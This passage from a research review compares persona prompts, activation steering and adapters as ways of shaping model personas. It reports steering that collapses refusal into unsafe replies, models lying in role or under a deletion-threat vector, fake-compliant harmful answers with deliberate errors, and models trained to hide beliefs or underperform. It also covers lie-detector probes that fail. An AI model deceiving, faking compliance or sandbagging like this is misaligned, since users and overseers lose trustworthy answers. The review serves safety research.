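| High agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Low neuroticism | −0.079 | 62.5% | 8.7% |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | −0.269 | 81.8% | 73.0% |
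| High conscientiousness and agreeableness, low neuroticism | −0.348 | 69.3% | 70.8% |

The geometry correctly predicts which end of the scale is more dangerous for four of the five single traits, so direction matters. But steering towards nearly every opposite also raised the rate far above the baseline. For the two combinations of traits, direction made little difference. Steering towards a reckless and hostile persona, the opposite of the conscientious and agreeable one, gave a rate of 73.0%.

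Adding vectors also produces a longer vector. Conscientiousness and agreeableness have a cosine of about 0.44, so their sum is √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.7 times as long as either alone. The sum of three traits is about 2.2 times as long. As the vector gets longer, the gap between opposite directions shrinks, as one would expect if strong steering of any kind disrupted refusal in this model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their account fits single traits in Llama but does not capture effects that arise when traits combine.

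Steering with a random vector of equal length would show how much of the rise comes from disruption. A random vector has almost no component along the refusal direction, so if it also produced many unsafe replies, the cosines could not be the main cause. Li and colleagues report no such control. Random vectors barely changed refusal in the harm-word experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but those experiments used different vectors and strengths, so they don't settle the question here.

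A single cosine may also be too crude a measure. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same Llama model, even five directions together fail to capture refusal in general contexts, beyond refusals for safety. Still, overlap with refusal probably explains some side effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and hallucination, chosen because they are not explicitly connected with refusal. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that overlap with the refusal direction explains why some vectors make a model less safe than others.

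The trait vectors had nearly the same arrangement in all four models. The cosine similarities between trait vectors in one model correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 with those in another. This arrangement therefore cannot explain why steering affected Llama so much more than the others.

A simpler explanation of the kind persona's behaviour is that the prompt and the vector describe different characters. A prompt about a thorough and caring person lets the model infer that this person would not help with fraud. The vector contains only what distinguished one set of sentences from another, which might be little more than diligence and willingness to help. The steered replies that Li and colleagues inspected were indeed more thorough and obliging than usual, as one would expect from a diligent assistant without scruples.

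### Matching the strength of a prompt and a vector

Researchers can adjust the strength of steering by scaling the vector, but a prompt has no comparable setting. Any difference between a prompted and a steered persona might therefore mean only that one intervention was stronger. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways, both in Llama.

Li and colleagues first matched how strongly the personality showed in harmless conversation. A judge model rated replies to 50 everyday prompts on each trait, from −2 to 2. They then chose the steering strength that brought the ratings closest to those of the prompted personas, averaged over three profiles. This was the strength they had already used in the main experiment, and it left an average gap of 0.22 points. The table shows the unsafe-response rates at that strength.

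| Profile | Prompted | Steered at matched strength |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic | 31.3% | 66.3% |

The careless persona became safer under steering, so the matched strength did not make steering more harmful in every case. But all three profiles used the same strength, and the match was worst for the conscientious and agreeable one, with a gap of 0.41 points. Weaker steering would have matched that profile slightly better.

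The second control varied the steering strength for five profiles. At a quarter of the main strength, the average unsafe-response rate was 11.3%, lower than under prompting, yet the order of the profiles was still almost exactly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. This is the best evidence that steering too strongly did not cause the reversal in these profiles. However, the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only five profiles, which included the clearest cases in both directions. With five profiles, −0.90 means a complete reversal except that two neighbours swapped places. Across all 24 profiles, the correlation was −0.371. At the main strength, the correlation among the five was −0.80 and no longer statistically significant.

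A prompted persona and a steered one can also sound equally conscientious in harmless replies even though the model's internal changes differ in size. Steering moved Llama's activations three to five times as far from their normal position as prompting did, and refusal may be more sensitive to such shifts than tone of voice is.

Li and colleagues compared activations to see whether the methods work through different routes. They report cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 between the two kinds of prompting and only 0.11 to 0.20 between prompting and steering, but the first range consists of averages over many layers and the second gives the lowest value at any layer. The averages for prompting and steering were 0.49 to 0.54, and the lowest values between the two kinds of prompting were 0.74 to 0.90. By either measure, steered activations were much less similar to prompted ones than the two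 kinds of prompted activations were to each other. Some of the internal analyses used steering four times as strong as in the main behavioural experiment, which would make prompting and steering look more different. The results come from three personas.

Other researchers choose steering strength based on the behaviour it produces. *Persona Dosing* (2026) lets the user request an average trait score, then calibrates the intervention to reach it and checks the result on new questions. This makes two steered personas easier to compare, but it matches only their behaviour, not how much the steering disturbs the model internally. To test whether prompts and vectors affect refusal differently, a researcher would ideally match both, but there may be no single strength that does.

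Part of the mismatch comes from steering with the same strength at every token. Varying the strength clearly helped Heyman and Vandeputte when they steered at one layer. When they steered at all layers, constant steering also worked well, and their best methods beat prompting. Some failures of steering may therefore come from applying it crudely.

### Steering reasoning models

A model that reasons before answering has more chances to detect a harmful request. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten profiles in two reasoning models of 32 billion parameters. Persona prompts without sample dialogues led to unsafe replies 21.5% of the time in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 23.3% in QwQ. Steering raised the conscientious and agreeable persona's rate of unsafe replies from 6.3% to 60.0% in the DeepSeek model, while steered QwQ gave unsafe replies to 9.3% of requests overall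 and showed no clear reversal.

Li and colleagues used much stronger steering here than in the main experiment. DeepSeek's neutral profile scored 28.8% and the other nine averaged 21.7%, so steering towards most personalities did not make the model more dangerous than it was in the neutral setting. In a smaller check at the original strength, the kind persona still had a higher rate (51.2%) than the careless one (33.8%). Stronger steering then reduced the careless persona's rate to 9.4%. Stronger steering therefore does not reliably increase harm, perhaps because the text breaks down or the model starts to refuse.

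QwQ's reasoning contained more phrases about policy and more reversals of an initial decision to comply. Li and colleagues found these by searching for fixed patterns, and they treat the link with safety as a hypothesis. DeepSeek's reasoning was much longer than QwQ's, but DeepSeek was no safer under prompting, so the amount of reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Prompting and adapting a model to approve a white lie

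The con artist's main trait is dishonesty, which the Big Five does not measure. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compares a persona prompt with an adapter as ways of pushing a model towards honesty or dishonesty. The adapter is a small trained change to the weights that rotates and rescales the directions some of the model's weight matrices use. It needs training, like fine-tuning, but as with steering, the experimenter can reverse it or switch it off, by changing its setting from +1 to −1 or 0.

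Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differed in a single word, "honest" or "dishonest". The training moved the activations in opposite ways at +1 and −1 and limited how much next-word probabilities could change. It used no examples of honest or dishonest answers, so the model could not learn to copy a particular lie.

The paper opens with an illustration in which a prompted model declines to be dishonest, while the adapted model says that a white lie is fine. The actual replies that Clark prints are less clear. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, had to decide whether someone who was late for work after a party should tell the boss a white lie. It answered yes under every condition. Only the probability of "yes" changed, as the table shows. (The percentages convert the log-odds that Clark reports.)

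| Method | Towards honesty | No push | Towards dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 53% | 75% | 59% |
| Adapter | 75% | 65% | 73% |

Telling the model to be dishonest made it less willing to lie than telling it to be a normal person. It also began its explanation with what it might feel "as a dishonest person". Clark takes such comments on the role as a sign of resistance. The adapted model made no such comment, but it had received no persona to comment on. Clark describes the adapter's effect as smooth and ordered, yet both settings increased approval of the lie.

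The averages over many dilemmas are more favourable to the adapter. On questions about honesty, it moved the score from −0.2 at one setting to 0.6 at the other, with 0.0 in between. The honest and dishonest prompts both gave −0.4, compared with 0.3 for the normal person. Both prompts changed the model's answers by the same amount, so it was responding to them without distinguishing honesty from dishonesty. This contradicts Clark's conclusion that the model resisted the personas entirely. The adapter was not specific to honesty either, since it also moved the score on mathematics questions from −0.3 to 0.7.

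The same problem appears in the main results. Clark's overall measure rises when answers about honesty change in both directions and falls when unrelated answers change. In the very small Gemma-3-1B, the adapter scored 31.2, while simple persona prompts scored 4.5 and prompts written by another language model scored 13.0. Yet the adapter changed 47% of the answers to control questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour, and only 30% of the answers about honesty. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 19.9 and the adapter scored 9.4, even after extra tuning. Trait steering had caused the same Llama model's safety to collapse, so a model can respond strongly to one kind of internal intervention and weakly to another.

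Clark also tested versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training. The adapter's score fell from 1.8 after training on example dialogues to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 in the finished chat model. In the version trained to reason, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference training and then rose to 6.4. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that preference training weakened evil and sycophancy vectors. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters near the output that block personas, but the scores are too low to support much of a conclusion, and the pre-trained model scored 0 even though it has no such filters.

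### Lying in role

A yes-or-no question cannot test whether a model playing a dishonest character can sustain the deception in its own words, as the role requires. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied this by casting QwQ-32B as an AI assistant with a profession and a secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and having a user ask a question that might expose it. They told the model in the prompt that it could choose to lie or be honest. Another language model then gave each reply a liar score from 0 to 1.

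| Condition | Average liar score |
|---|---|
| Free to lie or be honest | 0.70 |
| Free to choose, steered towards honesty | 0.59 |
| Free to choose, steered towards deception | 0.83 |
| Told to be honest, no steering | 0.53 |

QwQ played a deceiver even without steering. When the prompt told it to be honest, its prison guard character still reasoned beforehand that he could not mention his role in smuggling drugs into the prison, then left it out and blamed the drugs on gaps in the system. Steering with the vector strengthened or weakened the deception, but a plain instruction to be honest reduced it slightly more than steering did.

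Steering made a larger difference when the model was not given a character to play. In a second experiment, Wang, Zhang and Sun asked QwQ about simple facts and told it that it could always choose to lie. Without steering, it never lied. When they steered it with a vector computed from prompts that threatened it with deletion for telling the truth, it lied 40% of the time, and another 8% of the replies broke the required format. In one example, the model worked out the true answer, took the permission to lie as a hint that the user wanted a lie, and gave the false answer.

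In that example the vector changed how the model interpreted its instructions but did not remove its knowledge of the truth. The vectors of Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly changed how a model interpreted a user's motives. In other cases the model's reasoning ended in favour of honesty but its final answer was still a lie, so steering can also act after the model has apparently decided.

### Restoring honesty under a prompt to lie

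Steering can also oppose a dishonest persona. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) placed Llama-3.3-70B in roles where it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. One system prompt told it to report the mistake truthfully and another told it to deflect. They derived an honesty direction from the difference between the two and applied it in three ways.

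The first way adds the same vector to every activation. The other two, like activation capping, leave an activation alone unless its position ρ along the honesty direction v̂ falls below a boundary m:

- Steering to a target: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂
- Mirroring: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Here s is a target position on the honest side. If m = 4, s = 6 and α = 1, an activation at position 2 moves to 6 under both methods. One at 3.9 moves to 6 under the first method, but only to 4.1 under the second. Mirroring therefore makes large changes only to activations far on the dishonest side.

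This difference affected how much ability the model lost. In Llama, activations from ordinary tasks lay close to the boundary or below it, so steering to a target needlessly moved them a long way and made the model worse at general tasks. Mirroring did much less damage. Adding the same vector everywhere was the most harmful overall and caused the most repetition in long conversations.

The honesty direction worked on prompts quite different from those that produced it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they have learned, it raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with a target and to 75.5% with mirroring. Herbster and colleagues also tested it on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. That model's score had fallen to 46.2%, and the direction computed from the original model raised it to 79.4% with a target and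 74.6% with mirroring. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the model's behavior without destroying its internal distinction between honest and dishonest replies.

They also had copies of Llama play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must hide their identity from the other players, called crewmates. When they steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with a target and to 80% with mirroring. The 80% figure is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone, because steering to a target had reduced Llama's general ability and an impostor can also lose by playing badly. In both cases the model still had a prompt and an incentive to deceive, so steering can make the assistant more honest even when it has been prompted to play a role.

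How well steering works depends heavily on the quality of the vector. Herbster and colleagues cut the dishonesty rate on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in an earlier steering study they cite. They attribute the improvement mainly to better training examples and a careful choice of layer. Any comparison of prompting and steering tests one prompt against one vector, so a poor vector can make steering in general look weak.

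### Which characters steering can produce

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covers the widest range of behaviours. It compares prompting and steering as ways to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, recognisable types such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and bad conduct such as deception and manipulation. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the replies showed each behaviour.

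| Kind of behaviour | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned conduct | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Recognisable types | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for general dispositions and much worse for specific people. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's tendencies but cannot supply the facts that make up an identity. To play a pirate or Marie Curie, a model needs the pirate's vocabulary or Curie's life story, and a few words in a prompt are enough for it to recall either. On this view, a prompt would have to supply the name, history and voice of a novelist's con artist, and steering could at most make him more deceitful.

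The scores do not reflect how much less relevant and coherent the steered replies were. Their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with around 80 for prompted replies, and their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering well above the best strength. As the strength increased, the behaviour became clearer up to a point and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. A model could therefore score well for manipulation while failing to answer the question. The length of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked, with a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. Vectors computed from more examples kept working at higher steering strengths.

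The results provide little evidence about refusal because Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data. If those include refusals by Llama itself, the score of 69.4 for prompted misconduct describes only the replies in which Llama went along with the prompt. They also steered at a single layer of one small model, so the identities that failed might respond better at another layer or in another model.

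Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as their third method but report no results for it. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) includes fine-tuning in its tests of the Big Five traits. Prompting was the most effective method, followed by steering in well-chosen middle layers. In a test of extraversion, all three methods could raise or lower the trait, but fine-tuning covered a smaller range than the others on one of the measures. Steering at every layer worsened results on the most demanding test, in which the model makes decisions in open-ended situations. Agreeableness and neuroticism were hard to control on that test even with strong persona prompts.

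## Whether a role-playing model represents its false statements as true

A model playing a con artist has to write false statements. It might still represent them internally as false, as an actor does, and keep the default assistant's knowledge while performing the character. Or taking on the character might change what it represents as true, in which case the intervention has changed more than the model's choice of words. Herbster and colleagues' steering results suggest that even a misaligned model distinguishes honest from dishonest replies, but they don't show which claims the model places in each category.

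### Historical characters and outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, June 2026) tests this with people from the past rather than fictional villains, whose beliefs are often unclear. Its 15 personas include ten real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several classes. The four main classes differ in whether the statements are true today and whether the person would have accepted them.

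| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two classes of false statement, which cover similar topics. If playing Darwin changes only what the model writes, the model should still represent both classes as equally false. If it changes what the model represents as true, the representations of statements about the aether should move towards those of true statements, and the representations of statements that the Sun orbits the Earth should not.

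Sturgeon and colleagues gave models these personas with a system prompt, with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, with ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and with character training. The fine-tuned models also had the persona prompt during the tests. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. These models had no historical persona, so they tested them on false statements in 13 categories, from denials of atrocities to mistakes about geography. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

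To measure what a model represented as true, they trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false simple statements. They then put each test statement in a user's message and applied the probe to the activation at its last token. They rescaled the raw score s as follows:

s' = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here F is the average score of statements known to be false and T is the average score of statements known to be true, so a rescaled score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. If F = −2 and T = 3, a statement with a raw score of −1 has a rescaled score of 1/5, or 0.2. The lift is how much training raises a false statement's rescaled score.

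The researchers also tested behaviour. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own words, then told the model that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. A judge model decided whether the reply defended the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
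|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary persona fine-tuning changed what the model wrote but hardly changed its representation of truth, while emergent misalignment changed both. Character training made models defend their claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but produced a smaller lift. In Qwen 3 8B, the lift from character training was 0.089, again between the other two.

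Ordinary fine-tuning produced only a small lift even though the models took on the character. The fine-tuned models identified as the historical person 98.4% of the time, and the prompted ones always did, but a model can claim to be Darwin without representing Darwin's mistakes as true. The identification rates agree with Berczi and colleagues' finding that, in models that readily take on personas, a short prompt produces a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning does.

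### Giving way under challenge

In one exchange, the model fine-tuned to play Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it replied that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. It withdrew the claim while still speaking as Darwin, so rarely defending its false claims does not mean that the model dropped the role. A misaligned model, when challenged over its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities had done no harm, repeated the claim.

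The model playing Darwin may have backed down because it was playing him well. Its prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and a modest man might well give way when told that experts disagree. But the persona models defended true statements from their era 64.9% of the time, so modesty does not explain why they gave way so much more often on false ones. They almost never defended false statements that the person would have rejected (0.5%).

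The probe and the challenge test also agreed somewhat on individual statements. Persona-trained models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

Character-trained models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. These denials alone are hard to interpret, since a model playing Darwin convincingly should deny that DNA exists whatever it represents internally. The probe results are more informative. In Llama, truths that the person would have rejected scored lower after character training, relative to other truths from the era, but not after ordinary fine-tuning.

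### How firm the order is

The lift of 0.28 for emergent misalignment averages the two categories that moved most, denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The published lifts for Llama average about 0.11 across all 13 categories. Several of those categories are harmless controls that nobody would expect to move, but the comparison with character training clearly depends on which statements are included.

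However, the 56% figure for defended claims covers all 13 categories. The misaligned models also defended false control statements, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, at high rates, even though the lift for these statements was only 0.01 in Llama. A model can therefore defend a falsehood without a change in its representation of truth. The misaligned Llama defended only 35% of the true statements it was given, so its rigidity was selective, although Sturgeon and colleagues call it general. Perhaps training on bad advice teaches a model to defend false statements in particular.

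The lift for character training is also measured differently from the other two figures in the table, which are plain lifts. It is the lift of falsehoods the person would accept minus the lift of falsehoods the person would reject. The lower value comes from layer 30 of Llama and the higher from layer 56. The higher value is probably more trustworthy, because the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text could not separate true statements from false ones in chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30, but could at layer 56.

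Training can also rotate the truth direction, so that a probe trained on the original model no longer fits the new one. At layer 56, the cosine similarity between the original and retrained probes was 0.82 after ordinary persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training, so character training changed the representation most by this measure. The lift from character training also depends on the probe. It was 0.201 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original one, and 0.39 with the original direction and the averages for true and false statements recalculated on the trained model. All three are positive, so character training probably moves the persona's beliefs towards being represented as true, but it is unclear by how much.

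The amount of training does not explain the gap between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the lift was 0.17 and the model defended 3.3% of its false claims. When they trained it on the same number of examples of bad medical advice, the lift was 0.44 and it defended 45.8%.

The persona prompt had a small, selective effect. It lowered the probe's truth scores for every class of statement, even plain facts, but lowered them least for falsehoods the person would have accepted. The model also represented what the person would accept separately from what is true. A second probe distinguished accepted from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

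### True and false answers under the same persona prompt

These results depend on the probes, which may respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Bürger and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a chemist who believes in phlogiston. Three models answered yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the default assistant and once in character. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the persona. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 replies.

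They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score near 0 means the probe separates the answers well but rates the false ones as more truthful.

In the ordinary version of the test, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, after a prompt casting the model as a conspiracy theorist, the reply would be either the theorist's claim that the Moon landing was filmed on a set or the assistant's statement that it was real.

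The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the score on a test in which the false answer follows an instruction and the true answer breaks it.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
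| Truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score fell most for the probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which reads the model's activations at its reply to the question of whether it has just lied. Its score of 0.328 means that it usually marked the true answer as the lie. When the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the probe scored 0.991. It had apparently learned to detect answers that do not fit the character in the prompt, which are lies for the honest assistant but true statements for the conspiracy theorist.

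To find out what else the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies:

- Likelihood: a game awarded points for wrong answers, which made the wrong answer the more probable one.
- The persona's belief: the prompt described a character who privately holds a false belief but did not ask the model to express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asked for a number in square brackets, and the model's reply gave either the right sum in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets.

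Probes had the most trouble with compliance. In Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on it except one, whose scores were reversed on most of the tests. Post-training teaches models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe can easily confuse honesty with compliance.

The new probe is a simple classifier trained on basic facts and on questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly, which makes the true answer both unlikely and contrary to the instructions. Its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no personas. This score suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still distinguishes true from false statements about the Earth's shape, even when the prompt and the character favour the false ones.

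One possible weakness is that the assistant wrote all the true answers and the personas wrote all the false ones, so tone could help a probe separate them. The new probe had little chance to learn tone from bare facts. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that pre-training text describes these worlds so thoroughly that their facts become entangled with real ones.

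There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

### What the probe failures mean for the historical personas

The probe trained on plain statements is the closest match to the one that Sturgeon and colleagues used, and it did badly. Much of the problem was where it read the activations. Its score under the same persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when von Klinski and colleagues applied it at the marker that ends the reply instead of at the last token of the statement. The historical study also used the last token of the statement, but it used activations from layer 56 of Llama, whereas the probe that scored 0.607 used layer 18. At layer 56, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an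 AUROC of 0.92, so the failure at layer 18 may not carry over to the historical study.

Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the historical study put statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they placed the statements in the assistant's turn.

A probe that cannot distinguish compliance from truth should overstate how far a persona prompt moves Darwin's beliefs towards truth, because the model is prompted to assert them. The shift was small anyway, which strongly supports the conclusion that prompted role-play is shallow, as does the new probe's score of 0.976. The larger shifts after character training and emergent misalignment are less certain. Training on a worldview makes statements that fit it more probable, so the score of a probe that partly tracks probability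 would rise even if the representation of truth had not changed. The plain-statement probe avoided this error in Llama, scoring 0.982 on the likelihood test, but scored only 0.592 in Gemma 4. Applying the new probe to character-trained and misaligned models would be a useful check.

The direction that best detects a behaviour may also differ from the one that best controls it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared ways of computing directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, logistic regression gave the best detectors, but a difference of means gave the best steering vectors. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. The two persona studies relied on detection, so they show that the truth is still represented during role-play, but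 not that this representation affects what the character says.

### When a conversation changes the representation

Longer conversations can have a deeper effect than a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a factual question. They summarised how well the model separated right from wrong answers with a margin:

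margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q, and the sum covers all questions. A negative margin means the model represents the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

The margin turned negative after the user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation included a few reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the classifier was tracking which answer was expected, so they retrained it on data that included opposite-day examples. Von Klinski and colleagues later used the same idea in their new probe.

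The representation still changed when Gemma processed replayed conversations that a different model or a scriptwriter had written. In one, a model comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it praises the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. When two characters argued over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth during the argument.

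These results seem to conflict with the new probe's success under persona prompts. However, the persona test used a single question and answer, while the conversations contained many earlier statements by the character. Von Klinski and colleagues list the lack of long conversations as a limitation of their work. The subject matter also differed, and nobody can say with confidence how a question about a model's consciousness should be answered. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its claims are more clearly false.

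A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction changed the representations much less. A novelist who asks for a con artist's speech also presents it as fiction, so the model's representation of the facts should mostly stay the same. That representation may change more if the model gradually takes on a role in a conversation and nobody calls the role fiction.

### Whether role-play counts as deception

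*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, November 2025) argues that it is unclear whether a role-playing model is lying when it makes a statement it represents as false. The paper focuses on strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. An actor knowingly says false things, but the audience knows it is watching a play.

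They discuss an example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, in which the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze before he assured the president that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the president doesn't exist and the real user wrote the scene. When asked what sort of person would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. When told that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did.

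Other prompts seem to change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the prompt really changed Gemini's representation of its own identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

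Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model knows to be false. Smith and colleagues think this approach has the same difficulties. It is debatable whether a line in a story is false, and a prompt that changes the model's beliefs also changes which statements it knows to be false.

How to classify the flat-earther's reply therefore depends on the definition. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say. They justify this by the risk, since a user receives the same misinformation whatever the model's reasons. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise at the time, and they accept that a role-play prompt may lead the model to sincerely believe the falsehood. For Smith and colleagues, the reply need not be deceptive even if the model knows that it is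 false. The con artist is a clear example, because the novelist knows that he is lying but his lies are aimed at another character.

To get clearer examples of lying, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning mentioned the belief in both cases. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

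*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results from later probes trained separately for each model, with a median AUROC of about 0.91 on eight models trained to have hidden goals. The probes still scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Success on prompted role-play is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a model that lies because of its training.

Philosophers and researchers also disagree about whether the default assistant is itself a role. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (2026) describes a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the assistant instead of playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked what, in that case, Claude is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, since that looks much like playing Kennedy.

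An experiment with Qwen3-32B shows why it is hard to separate role-play from belief. According to *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026), researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief. The model had learned a fact about a character named Qwen3, so it acted as if it held the belief only when the system prompt called it Qwen3.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* (2025) argues that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing someone who believes it. It suggests testing with harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play those, which would make refusal a partial test of sincerity. In the Qwen3 experiment, the effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. This could be because the model was role-playing and did so less for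 harmful beliefs, or because harmful beliefs are harder to train into a model.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The default assistant can also give false answers without playing another character. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. Its open admission makes this hardly deceptive, but other models do not admit that they gave a wrong answer deliberately.

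Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied replies that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them useless. In one, QwQ-32B described how to make a dangerous substance from chemicals that do not exist. To find out how often models prefer such replies to refusing, they gave more than 80 models harmful requests and the options to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a fake answer.

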